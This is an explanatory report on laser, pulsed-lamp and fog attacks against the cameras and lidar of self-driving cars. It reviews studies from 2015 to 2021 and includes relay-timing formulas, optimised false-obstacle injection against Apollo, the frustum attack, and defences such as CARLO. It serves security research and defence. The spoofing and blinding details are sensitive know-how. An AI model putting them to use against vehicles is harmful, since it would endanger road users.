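# Laser and fog attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars

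## How a self-driving car uses light to see

Laser and fog attacks are attempts to mislead a self-driving car by altering the light that reaches its sensors. These cars have cameras, which collect light from the scene, and many also have lidar, which measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to reflect back. Over the past decade or so, researchers have aimed lasers and pulsed lamps at these sensors, and put artificial fog in front of them, to learn whether they could make a car detect an obstacle on an empty road or miss a real one.

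"Environmental attack" is the umbrella term for attacks that change the light or air between the scene and the sensor without altering the car's software. The software runs as its makers wrote it, but on bad data. A fairly long chain of processing separates that data from the brakes.

### Lidar: distance from time

A lidar fires a short pulse of infrared laser light in a known direction, records the moment of firing and waits for light to come back. The distance follows from the delay:

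d = c·Δt/2

Here d is the distance to the object, c is the speed of light (about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, or billionth of a second) and Δt is the time between firing and echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. If an echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the light has covered 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. According to *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a study of attacks on the sensor, most commercial lidars work this way and use a wavelength of 905 nanometres, just outside what the human eye can see.

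The formula gives the correct distance only if the returning light is the light the lidar sent out. A photodetector responds to any light of the right wavelength, and a simple lidar cannot tell its own echo from someone else's pulse. In lidar spoofing, an attacker exploits this by sending laser light into a lidar so that it records false distances. An injection attack adds points for objects that do not exist, and a removal attack makes the points of a real object disappear. Some newer models fire at irregular moments or mark their pulses, which makes pulses from other sources easier to reject. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, lists both features among recent improvements.

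Echoes are also faint, and the electronics have to pick them out of background noise. *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022) explains that an echo's power depends on the distance, how well the surface reflects, and how much light the air removes along the way. Fog removes light on both legs of the trip. An echo that the lidar accepts and turns into a distance is called a return. If no clear spike of light arrives before the timer runs out, the lidar records nothing for that direction, and the gap looks the same whether the pulse went into open sky or something absorbed it.

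Each pulse measures in only one direction, so the lidar sweeps its beam across the surroundings and collects the results into a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points from one scan. Each point usually also includes the strength of its echo. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) analyses data from the Ouster OS1, a spinning lidar that turns ten times a second and takes 64 × 1,024 measurements per turn, or about 655,000 a second.

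A laser beam is a narrow cone, so a single pulse can strike two surfaces and produce two echoes. As a result, a lidar's distance readings can be inconsistent even without an attack. Rife and Li tested this with a lidar that was almost still. When they aimed it at a flat wall, the distances scattered by about 2 centimetres. When they aimed it at a window, three of 30 readings came from the glass, and the rest appeared to come from the room behind it. Along one direction through a tree, the distances differed by as much as 2 metres between scans.

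A lidar needs a rule for which echo to keep when a pulse returns more than one. Rife and Li describe units that let the user choose between the strongest and the last return. Aerial mapping uses the last because it often comes from the ground beneath the trees, while cars generally use the strongest. A lidar can also keep the first echo to arrive, and some newer models record several. If a pulse crosses a thin patch of mist 5 metres ahead and then hits a wall at 30 metres, a lidar that keeps the first return may report 5 metres. One that keeps the strongest reports 30, unless the mist is dense enough to return a brighter echo than the wall. To replace the true echo, a spoofed pulse has to arrive earlier under a first-return rule and be brighter under a strongest-return rule.

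### Cameras: exposure, saturation and rows

A camera records incoming light without emitting any or measuring a delay. Its image sensor is a grid of pixels, each with a photodiode that converts light into electric charge. The exposure time is how long a pixel gathers light for one image, and a longer exposure makes the image brighter, as Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) explain in *They See Me Rollin'*.

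A camera pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, more light doesn't change its reading, and it appears white whether the scene contains a lamp or a pedestrian in front of a lamp. This state, in which a sensor receives too much light to distinguish bright from dark, is called saturation. Software can't recover the lost detail from that image because the sensor never recorded it.

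Even on an ordinary street, a camera can struggle to capture both the bright and dark areas. *Smart Cameras* (2020) notes that the brightest part of a natural scene can be more than 100,000 times as bright as the darkest, which is far too wide a range for one exposure. In an example from *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), a short exposure keeps a bright sky from saturating but makes cars in the shade harder to see.

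The camera measures the brightness of the images it has just taken, then lengthens the next exposure if they are too dark or shortens it if they are too bright. This works well while the light changes slowly. *JOCA* (2025), a study of camera control, simulated sudden jumps between night and day as a stand-in for tunnels, and found that a controller relying only on the previous frame's brightness often produced saturated images when dark turned to bright. Conventional methods also compute one exposure setting for the whole camera at each instant, according to *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026), a paper on reading a driver's pulse by camera. A strong light in one corner can therefore saturate the pixels it hits and, because the camera shortens the exposure in response, darken the rest of the picture.

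Many car cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to capture a wider range of brightness. One version takes a short and a long exposure in quick succession, then combines the highlights from the first with the shadows from the second. This method depends on the light staying steady between the two exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tried to violate that condition with a pulsed lamp.

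Timing matters inside a single exposure too. Most cheap image sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row, usually from top to bottom. (A global shutter exposes all rows at once, but the extra circuitry costs money.) *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the time that one frame takes:

capture time = number of rows × readout time per row + exposure time

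If a sensor has 1,000 rows, starts each row 20 microseconds after the one above and exposes it for 5 milliseconds (round numbers, for illustration), the bottom row starts about 20 milliseconds after the top one and the whole frame takes about 25 milliseconds. A lamp that flashes briefly during the frame brightens only the rows gathering light at that moment, which leaves a stripe across the picture. Flicker attacks create these stripes deliberately. Similar stripes appear by accident in indoor photographs lit by dimmed LED lamps, which flicker too fast for people to notice.

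### From points and pixels to the brakes

Raw data from either sensor passes through several programs before it influences the car. On the camera side an image signal processor turns the sensor's output into a colour picture, reduces noise and scales the result; Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trace this pipeline layer by layer. ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a kind of survey common in security research.)

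Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes the steps it uses to process lidar data. It first deletes points that lie on the car's own body and mirrors, then corrects for the car's movement during the scan. An outlier filter then deletes points that look like noise, such as those from rain or insects. One simple version, Autoware's *voxel_grid_outlier_filter*, divides space into small boxes, 30 centimetres wide by default, and deletes the points in any box that holds too few. This removes a lone raindrop but keeps a van. Because the filter only counts points, it may also delete a real object that has lost most of them.

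The remaining data goes to an object detector, nowadays a neural network, which outputs boxes with labels such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score for each. Lidar detectors often first summarise the point cloud as a grid of cells or a view from above, because a single sensor can deliver millions of points a second.

Sensor fusion then combines several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Some systems merge camera and lidar data inside a neural network, while others apply fixed rules to the finished bounding boxes. According to Guesmi and Shafique, fusion assumes that at least one sensor is reliable under most conditions. That assumption is reasonable for a laser attack on one lidar, but less so for fog, which degrades cameras and lidar at the same time.

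The software then tracks each object by linking its boxes across successive frames and estimating its position and speed. Tracking is the main reason a single wrong frame need not change what the car does. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual settings for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The tracker accepts a new object only after 6 frames of consistent detection (a fifth of a second) and drops a known object only after 60 frames without a match (two seconds). A phantom that appears in only one frame therefore never becomes an obstacle. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the software keeps tracking the pedestrian, using a position extrapolated from earlier frames.

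Making a detector miss 60 times in a row is hard. If every frame were independent, an attack that fooled the detector in 98% of frames would achieve 60 misses in a row only about 30% of the time. The strongest road test that Jia and colleagues could cite in 2019 used adversarial stickers and a car driving at 30 km/h. It fooled the detector in 72% of frames, which by the same arithmetic gives about three chances in a billion. Real frames are not independent, because an attack that works now will probably work a thirtieth of a second later, so this calculation overstates the protection, perhaps by a lot.

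Tracking has two other weaknesses. The two-second grace period does not apply to an object the car has never tracked, so an attack that hides a pedestrian from the start only has to prevent six consistent detections, which is much easier than erasing a pedestrian the car is already tracking. Tracking can also prolong an error. Jia and colleagues replaced a car's box in the detector's output with one shifted slightly sideways, so the tracker computed a false speed and moved the car's predicted position in the wrong direction. With three altered frames, this attack succeeded nearly every time on 20 recorded video clips, compared with at most 25% of the time for attacks aimed only at the detector. But the researchers controlled individual pixels in those frames, and a lamp or a bank of fog probably could not place a false box so precisely.

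After tracking, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, a planning module chooses a path and a speed, and a control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Errors can grow or fade in these stages. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes a case in which an attacker injects a ghost car at medium range. If the ghost car moves and lasts long enough for the tracker to accept it, the prediction module may extend its path into the victim's lane, and the planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. According to the review, this is more feasible than placing a ghost car within 5 metres of the bumper, which remains difficult against modern lidars.

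### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

Environmental attacks are related to adversarial examples, which are better known. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a neural network misreads it, often by changes too small for a person to notice. In the digital version, the attacker edits the data in the computer, pixel by pixel or point by point, usually after calculating which small change will most disrupt the network's output. Physical versions also exist, such as stickers on a stop sign.

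Researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows how it works inside, including the model's parameters, and can compute the alteration directly. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes one way a black-box attacker can work without that knowledge, which is to build the alteration against their own model and hope that it also works on the target.

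The terms fit light and fog attacks a little loosely, because the attacker often needs to know about the sensor and hardly anything about the neural network. For instance, Köhler and colleagues could predict the size of the stripes on a rolling-shutter image from the camera's published data sheet. Keeping the driving software secret gives limited protection, because nearly every attack covered by *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) worked without prior knowledge of the system.

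### Three levels of success

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. But "intended effect" can mean three different things, for example when an attack is meant to hide a pedestrian 30 metres ahead.

An attack meant to hide a pedestrian can succeed at three levels. It succeeds at the sensor's output if her points vanish from the point cloud, or if the camera image turns white where she stands. It succeeds at the model's output if the detector draws no box around her, which may happen even when most of her points survive, though a detector may also find her from only a handful. It succeeds at the level of the car's behaviour if the car fails to brake or brakes too late. Fusion or tracking may compensate for a missed detection in time, and a detector that misses her at 60 metres but finds her at 40 may leave the car ample room to stop.

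A 90% success rate at the first level is therefore weak evidence of success at the third. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving software and found that 90.5% of the works evaluated individual components, while only 25.4% evaluated the whole system (some did both). They then tested attacks that hide stop signs from a camera, in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Component and whole-system results differed widely and often contradicted each other.

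Measuring the third level properly requires a closed-loop test, in which the driving software controls the car, either in simulation or on a track. Replaying recorded sensor data is cheaper, but the software can't slow the car in a recording, so the next view of the pedestrian is the same whether or not the software decides to brake.

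## The 2015 laser-pointer tests on a camera and a lidar

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, a 2015 paper by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, describes laboratory experiments in which they shone lamps and lasers at a camera and a lidar. The experiments, which did not involve a car, were the first to draw wide attention to these attacks.

The camera was a Mobileye C2-270, a unit that sits behind the windscreen and warns the driver about pedestrians, lane departures and vehicles that are too close. It is a driver aid, not a part made for driverless cars. The lidar was an ibeo LUX 3, which scans four layers across a 110-degree view, reaches up to 200 metres and can record up to three echoes per pulse. The team worked black-box, with only the data sheets to go on. They had in mind an attacker with little money, sitting in another vehicle or waiting at the roadside, and so they kept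 to commodity hardware costing less than 60 dollars. (That figure seems to leave out the laboratory signal generators that timed the false lidar echoes.)

### Blinding the camera

For the first camera test, the researchers placed each lamp 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres from the lens, once in a dark room and once in a room lit to 250 lux, which is on the dim side for an office. They measured the effect through the picture's tonal distribution, a count of how many pixels have each of 256 shades of grey. They then correlated the count with the light off and the count with the light on. A value near 1 means that the mix of shades barely changed, and a value near 0 means that it changed a great deal. At full power the results were:

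| Light source | Dark, 0.5 m | Dark, 2 m | Lit, 0.5 m | Lit, 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 nm LED (near ultraviolet) | 0.084 | 0.758 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| White LED | 0.109 | 0.323 | 0.400 | 0.927 |
| 850 nm LED (infrared) | 0.165 | 0.911 | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| 940 nm LED array (infrared) | 0.613 | 0.069 | 0.832 | 0.986 |
| 650 nm laser (red) | 0.152 for all conditions | | | |

At half a metre, most of the lamps badly disrupted the camera's image in the dark, but only the white LED did so in the lit room. There, the camera had already reduced its sensitivity, and the lamps had to compete with a brighter background.

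Petit and colleagues give the laser a single figure because, they write, neither distance nor room light nor power changed its effect. They call it the most effective source for this reason, although three of the four lamps beat it with lower scores at some distance in the dark. At full power in the dark, the infrared array's effect grew as the array moved away from the camera. The researchers expected the reverse and offer no explanation.

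A tonal distribution records which shades a picture contains but not where they are, so a low score shows that the picture changed a lot, not that it hid a pedestrian. In a second test, the team played dashboard footage on a tablet in front of the camera and connected the unit to a simulator that reported a speed of 130 km/h (the unit gives no collision warnings below 40 km/h). The unit's display showed the vehicle ahead when the laser was off and went blank when the laser was on the lens. The attack succeeded at the level of the model's output, but this was a single demonstration with no count of trials, so it yields no attack success rate.

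The researchers also switched lights on suddenly to see how long the camera's automatic exposure took to settle. They report "blinding times" of up to 6 seconds for the infrared lamps, under 2 seconds for the white LED and infinity for the laser, meaning that the camera never adapted to the beam. The infrared figures need some care because, in the one run that the team plotted, the lamp stayed on for about 5 seconds and the picture recovered 0.3 seconds after it went off. Most of the reported 5.3 seconds is therefore the time the lamp was on.

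Stottelaar's thesis on the same experiments, *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (2015), reports that cheap low-power visible lasers could blind the Mobileye camera. The camera was also sensitive to cheap near-infrared lights, but they could not blind it.

A year later, Yan, Xu and Liu ran similar tests in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) and got a different result for infrared. They pointed an ordinary LED, a red 650 nm laser and an 850 nm infrared LED at a camera that faced a calibration board one metre away. The ordinary LED whited out the entire picture when aimed at the lens, but hid only the centre when aimed at the board. The laser had almost no effect when aimed at the board, but blinded the camera for about 3 seconds when aimed at the lens. It also burned a permanent black curve into the image when they held it on the lens for a few seconds from within half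 a metre, and only a new sensor chip could remove the curve. The infrared LED had no effect, which they attributed to the camera's filters.

The two results are compatible if the Mobileye let infrared through and the second camera did not. An infrared filter is cheap protection against infrared lamps, but a filter that blocked a red laser would also block the red of brake lights and stop signs.

Yan and colleagues are better known for their work on a Tesla Model S, but the camera tests they describe took place on a bench. On the Tesla, they attacked the radar and the ultrasonic parking sensors, neither of which uses light. Sophos' *Tesla Model S's autopilot can be blinded with off-the-shelf hardware* (2016) reported Tesla's reply that the attacks could not be reproduced outside the lab.

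### How distance weakens the light

Half a metre to two metres is a long way from a road. Petit and colleagues comment on longer ranges with a rule of thumb: by the inverse-square law, they write, the number of light sources an attacker needs "grows exponentially with the distance." The law they cite gives a different result. Light from a bare lamp spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so

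light needed at distance r = light needed at distance r₀ × (r/r₀)²

Moving a lamp from 0.5 to 2 metres away therefore requires 16 times as much light, and moving it from 0.5 to 50 metres requires 10,000 times as much. If the requirement grew exponentially, it would multiply by the same factor for every metre added. A 16-fold increase over the first 1.5 metres would then mean that the multiple at 50 metres had 40 digits.

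A lamp moved from half a metre to 50 metres delivers 0.01% of the light it did, a loss large enough to rule out most cheap lamps, especially by day. A laser loses less because its light stays in a narrow beam. As long as the beam is narrower than the lens, all of it goes in, which fits the finding that distance made no difference within two metres. If a beam widens by one millimetre per metre (a round number, for illustration), it is about 5 centimetres across at 50 metres, and a lens 5 millimetres wide catches about 1% of it. Far enough out, the laser light reaching the lens also falls with the square of the distance, but the loss begins only once the beam is wider than the lens.

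Someone has to keep the narrow beam on the lens. Petit and colleagues measured the beam at 1.5 millimetres wide from half a metre away, and they concede that a person would find it very hard to hold on a moving car.

### False echoes in the lidar

After each shot, the LUX 3 has to wait about 1.33 microseconds for echoes, the time light takes to travel 200 metres and back. It registers any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives in that window as an echo.

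In a relay attack, a light detector picks up the lidar's pulse and a laser sends a copy back. If the device stands at distance D and answers after a delay τ, the false point appears at

d = D + c·τ/2

If a device 10 metres from the lidar sends back a copy of each pulse 50 nanoseconds after receiving it, the lidar will place the resulting point too far away. The pulse and the copy each take about 33 nanoseconds to travel the 10 metres, so the lidar measures roughly 117 nanoseconds in total, which it converts to 17.5 metres. The extra 7.5 metres come from the delay. With no delay, the point would appear at the device's own position. A plain relay can't copy a pulse before it arrives, so it can only put points behind the attacker.

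Petit and colleagues placed the lidar one metre from a wall. During the relay attack, the lidar also registered echoes at 20 and 50 metres. The researchers then added an adjustable delay and sent repeated copies of the signal, which produced false walls at about 40, 50 and 70 metres. They call this second step spoofing, using the word more narrowly than this report does.

The LUX 3 still detected the real wall. It keeps up to three echoes per pulse, so it recorded the wall as the first echo and the fakes as the second and third. A lidar that kept only the first echo would have reported just the wall.

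The team could not place a false point nearer than 20 metres. They attribute this to a delay of 64 nanoseconds in their cables and circuits, "corresponding to the 20 meters", but that conversion doesn't halve the distance to account for light travelling out and back. A 64-nanosecond delay shifts a point by 9.6 metres, so either the delay was about twice as long or something else contributed.

The LUX 3 has a built-in tracker that sorts points into objects such as cars, trucks and pedestrians. It labelled the false walls "Unknown big" and occasionally "Car", but it did not track them consistently. One false wall received three different identity numbers in less than half a second, which means that the tracker repeatedly lost it and registered it as a new object. A planner that relies on an object's history would have had little data to use, although a large unknown object 40 metres ahead could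 be reason enough to brake.

The tracker can follow at most 65 objects, and Petit and colleagues argue that a flood of fakes could crowd out real ones. This would be worse than phantom braking, because the car might then hit something it had stopped tracking. Their paper gives no measurements of such an overload. Brad Templeton, a self-driving-car consultant, saw Petit present the work that July. He wrote in Robohub's *Tricking LIDAR and robocars* (2015) that the team did demonstrate the overload, but on the manufacturer's basic software, which Google and most other developers did not use. He added that even a tracker with a fixed limit should detect when it is full and report a fault.

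### What the press reported

Journalists first reported the tests in September 2015, before Petit had presented the paper at the Black Hat Europe security conference, so they relied mostly on an interview he had given to *IEEE Spectrum*. Sophos' *Self-driving cars can be stopped with a laser pointer* (2015) reported that Petit had used a pointer to make a car slow down or stop for phantom objects. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars could be vulnerable to hacking* (2015), summarising the BBC, also said the illusion caused a car to slow or halt.

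Neither sensor was connected to a car, so no car slowed down. The reports also merged two separate experiments. A laser pointer blinded the camera, but creating false objects on the lidar needed infrared pulses timed to the lidar's own. The Los Angeles Times' *Lasers pose risk to self-driving cars, researcher finds* (2015) described this correctly and said that shining a pointer at a self-driving vehicle would not shut it down.

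The reported range was also wrong. Popular Science's *Hackers can trick lidar used in autonomous cars with laser pointer* says the method "worked up to about 300 feet" away, but Petit and colleagues state that they ran no range tests on the lidar. They mention 100 metres only as the reach of their laser, and they note that reach is the easier half of the problem. The device also has to detect the lidar's pulses to respond to them, and the pulses spread out with distance, so a small detector far away will probably miss most of them.

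The researchers were franker about the limitations of their tests than most of the coverage was. They worked only indoors and with raw sensor data, and had no access to a complete driving system, which might have filtered out the fakes. They expected similar results outdoors, but this was a guess. In slides for a workshop the following year, Petit (2016) still listed inserting a fake object "while in motion" as a goal, and tests at road speed came years later.

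### Saturation, and false points in front of the attacker

The restriction to points behind the attacker seriously limited the attack. An attacker driving ahead of the victim gains little by faking a wall, because their own car is already a nearer obstacle. Shin, Kim and colleagues overcame this restriction in *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017) using a different lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning unit with 16 layers and a range of 100 metres.

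To make a false point appear closer than the attacking device, an attacker must anticipate the lidar's pulses instead of responding to them. Suppose the attacker is 12 metres away and wants a point at 5 metres. An echo from 5 metres returns 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, but light from the attacker takes 40 nanoseconds to arrive. The attacker must therefore send the false pulse about 7 nanoseconds before the lidar fires, which requires knowing when it will fire. The VLP-16 fired at such regular intervals that an attacker could predict the next pulses from earlier ones, and Shin and colleagues produced false points between the lidar and a device 12 metres from it. They concluded that small random changes in the firing times would prevent this at little cost. Templeton had suggested the same remedy in 2015.

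Shin and colleagues also saturated a lidar, the VLP-16. With a weak infrared source, it reported many false points scattered at random in the direction of the light. The researchers think the added light raised the background almost to the detection threshold, so ordinary noise repeatedly exceeded it. A strong source blinded the lidar across a whole sector, and a metal plate about 40 centimetres square disappeared from the point cloud. This attack needs no timing. The loss of a whole sector is hard to overlook, but the researchers found no function in the VLP-16 that would raise an alarm. A car that detected the attack could slow down and pull over.

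Why a sector, when a lidar looks in only one direction at a time? The receiver needs to face the direction of a pulse only until the echo is back, which for 100 metres takes 667 nanoseconds. At its fastest setting, 20 turns a second, the VLP-16 rotates through 7,200 degrees per second, so in that time it turns by

7,200 × 0.000000667 ≈ 0.0048 degrees

A receiver with such a narrow view would be almost immune to light from the side. Shin and colleagues estimated from their spoofing tests that the actual angle was about 2 degrees, some 400 times wider, and the weak source scattered false points across as much as 20 degrees. Designers can't simply narrow the view, because that also makes the receiver less sensitive.

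Strong light striking the VLP-16's curved glass at a slant caused false points in directions where there was no light source. The glass was probably refracting or reflecting the light, though the researchers did not take the unit apart to check. On a road, this might let an attacker in the next lane put false points in the victim's lane.

The receiver's angle also limited the number of points the team could inject deliberately. They never managed more than ten, in a line 2 degrees wide, whereas the false walls on the LUX 3 had spanned about 30 degrees. At 55 metres, the British Highway Code's braking distance from 60 miles per hour, a 2-degree line is 1.9 metres wide, about the width of a car. A real object of that width would have returned about twenty points per layer at the setting they used, so the fake was only moderately sparse.

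Shin and colleagues argue that a car with so little room would have to brake or swerve without checking whether the points were real. They could not test this because Velodyne supplied no software for recognising or tracking objects. They showed that the injection also worked outdoors in sunlight, which Petit's group had predicted but not tested. Later researchers used injection attacks to test whether a modern neural network would mistake a handful of false points for a car.

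## Laser pulses that create false obstacles and false positions

At first, the false points did not fool anything. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the injection attack of Shin's group with better equipment and tried it indoors on the same lidar, the VLP-16. They could place about 100 points, up from ten, across all 16 layers. About 60 were stable, but the points still covered only 8 degrees horizontally.

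The researchers then added these points to point clouds that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California. They ran the result through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They first tested the points from Shin's experiments and from their own. They then placed their own points at 100 different angles around the car, and finally tried 100 random patterns of 160 points, 4 to 6 metres away. Apollo detected no obstacle in any of these tests.

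Cao and colleagues think the patterns were too narrow and too sparse. At 7 metres, 8 degrees spans about one metre, roughly half the width of a car, and a real car at that distance can return a thousand points.

### Searching for a pattern that works

Apollo divides the ground around the car into a grid of 512 × 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their count and greatest height. A neural network then gives each cell an "objectness" score, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and a "positiveness" score, the confidence of the detection. Apollo drops cells with an objectness below 0.5, joins the others into clusters and drops any cluster whose average positiveness is below 0.1.

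An attacker therefore needs points that raise both scores at a chosen spot. Cao and colleagues wrote this as an optimisation problem:

minimise, over θ, τ and s, the sum over all cells of (1 − positiveness × objectness) × weight

The weight is largest at the chosen spot and decreases with distance. The search starts from a pattern of false points recorded from the real lidar. It can turn the whole pattern around the lidar (θ), move it nearer or farther (τ) and stretch its height (s). It can't move points individually, because the researchers wanted to keep the pattern within what their laser could do. The attack is white-box, since the search needs the network's parameters to find changes that lower the sum.

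Optimisers usually follow the slope downhill. Here the surface was bumpy at a small scale and almost flat at a large one, so the search kept getting stuck. It succeeded in only 18.9% of cases on average across patterns of 20, 40 and 60 points. Starting the search from many different positions raised the average to 43.3%. The researchers call this a 2.65-fold improvement, but the ratio of the two averages is 2.3. The success rate of about 75% in the paper's abstract applies only to 60-point patterns.

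These rates describe the model's output. The researchers tested 300 frames from a 30-second recording and counted an attack as successful if Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. Apollo labelled every successful fake a vehicle, although the researchers had not aimed for that label. Reflections from the road helped the attack. One fake consisted of 20 injected points, but the obstacle Apollo reported contained 283. The rest were ordinary ground reflections, which the view from above had merged with the false points because it loses most of the information about height. Cao and colleagues propose filtering out ground reflections first as one defence.

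The tracker ignores objects that appear only briefly, so a pattern computed for one frame is of little use unless it also works in the frames that follow. Patterns with 60 points worked, on average, in more than 75% of the next 15 frames (about 1.5 seconds of driving).

To test the car's response, the researchers fed a series of frames in which the attack had succeeded into Sim-control, Apollo's tool for replaying recorded drives. In one scenario the car went from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, a deceleration of at least 12 metres per second squared, or 1.2 g. The tyres of an ordinary car usually can't deliver that much. Sim-control has no physics engine, so the simulated car follows the planner's commands exactly. The test therefore shows that Apollo commanded an emergency stop, but not how a real car would have carried it out.

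In the other scenario, the car was waiting at a red light and stayed there after the light turned green because of the false obstacle ahead. By default, Apollo steers around stationary obstacles only if they are at least 15 metres away. This attack looks more practical because a waiting car is a much easier target for a laser than a moving one. Cao and colleagues had aimed only at a lidar in a room, and they say it would take road tests to prove that a laser can hit one on a moving car.

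### Sparse cars and missing obstructions

The optimised patterns did not transfer to other software. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) made 20 patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN, two widely used detectors of different design. They were also puzzled that any network would accept the original attack's 60 points, since a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000.

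A real car returns only a few points in two situations: when another object partly hides it, and when it is far away. A useful detector has to recognise cars in both. Sun and colleagues suspected that the detectors had learned to accept cars with few points without learning that such cars should be partly hidden or far away.

They tested this with KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and digitally moved them to empty road 5 to 8 metres ahead. All three detectors still reported every car, and the confidence scores hardly changed. The same happened with 100 cars that had originally been more than 30 metres away. One of the sparsest examples, with 38 points and a width of less than 5 degrees, fooled all three detectors.

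The researchers give a reason for each result. These networks respond most strongly to patterns within a small area. The car in front stands some distance from the car it partly hides, so a network can learn to infer the rest of the hidden car without checking for the one in front. Engineers also design detectors to recognise a car equally well wherever it stands, which makes distance a weak clue.

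An attacker can exploit this simply by imitating a partly hidden car. With more than 60 points, this black-box attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, across about 15,000 recorded point clouds. Almost all of these tests were digital. The team produced only two of the patterns with a real laser in the laboratory, one with 140 points and one with 47, and could control the points only to within about 10 centimetres. These two patterns fooled PointPillars 98% of the time, Apollo 88% and PointRCNN 75% when pasted into the KITTI recordings.

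PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to fool as training made them more accurate. When Sun and colleagues added fake cars to the training data, the attack's success rate against PointPillars fell only from 83.6% to 70.1%, and both detectors became markedly worse at finding real cars that were largely hidden.

### Checking for empty space

Sun and colleagues' defence, CARLO, leaves the detector alone and checks its results against the physics of light. If a pulse returns from the road 20 metres away, the air along its whole path must have been clear. Each return therefore shows that a thin line of space is empty, and together the returns show how much of a reported car is really air:

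free-space ratio = empty cells in the box ÷ all cells in the box

The cells are 25-centimetre cubes. A real car stops the pulses at its surface, so most of the box behind that surface is hidden and few cells count as empty. Pulses pass through a sparse fake, so its ratio of empty cells is high. The ratios of real and fake cars did not overlap in the team's data, even after allowing for errors in the position of the box.

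This check took about 100 milliseconds per car, which is as long as a lidar turning ten times a second needs for a whole scan. CARLO therefore begins with a quicker one:

penetration ratio = points behind the box ÷ all points in the same line of sight

It takes about 5 milliseconds but is less reliable, because reflections from the ground make real and fake cars harder to tell apart. CARLO uses it to classify the obvious cases and measures free space only for the rest, averaging 8.5 milliseconds per car.

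CARLO cut the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 9.5% against fakes of up to 200 points, the most the team could inject reliably. The average across smaller and larger fakes was 5.5%. About 0.5% of the objects CARLO rejected were real cars, all at least 40 metres away. A second defence, SVF, retrains the detector with an added view from the lidar's own position, in which a hidden car and the object hiding it appear side by side. SVF reduced the average success rate to 2.3% but made the detector slightly less accurate on ordinary scenes.

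Both defences assume that fakes are sparse. Sun and colleagues concede that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points in the right places, software might be unable to tell the fake from a real car, and braking would be the safer choice. Attackers have since injected more points than that. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks, cites work that injected thousands of points per frame, enough to form object-like shapes.

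### False points behind a real car

A camera offers a more direct check, because it can show whether there is a car at all. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested four camera-lidar detectors and found that this check worked well against ordinary injection. Three of the detectors generally accepted fewer than 5% of the fakes. The exception was EPNET, and nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

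They then looked for false points that a camera image would not contradict. A camera maps a point in the scene to a position (u, v) in the image:

u = f·X/Z and v = f·Y/Z

Here X is how far the point lies to the side, Y is its height relative to the camera, Z is its distance and f is the focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves u and v unchanged, so a single pixel corresponds to a line of possible points. A box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid of space with its tip at the camera. The "frustum attack" is named after the frustum, a slice of such a pyramid.

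If an attacker places false points inside this pyramid, they fall within the car's box in the image whatever their distance. The camera correctly indicates a car in that direction, and the false points supply the wrong distance. The car's apparent size is in principle a clue to its distance, since a car looks about a fifth smaller at 32 metres than at 25, but the fusion systems in the study did not use that clue well enough to reject the false points. Two cameras side by side can measure distance, but Hallyburton and colleagues argue that an existing defence with stereo cameras would still miss the attack because it compares too few points. They did not run that defence.

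The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the software. In one example, the real car was 25 metres away and the lidar data contained 238 points from it. The researchers added a random cluster of 20 points 7 metres behind it, and a fusion detector called Frustum PointNet reported one car, at the false position. This detector allows only one object per box in the image, so the false car replaced the real one. Random clusters worked about as well as patterns copied from real cars.

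Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on KITTI recordings, against three lidar-only and four fusion detectors. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 metres in front of the real car to 30 metres behind it. For real cars 15 to 40 metres away, close to 100% were "attackable" with every detector, meaning that at least one combination of number and position created a false object. An attacker on the road wouldn't know in advance which combination would work, so a single attempt is less likely to succeed than that figure suggests.

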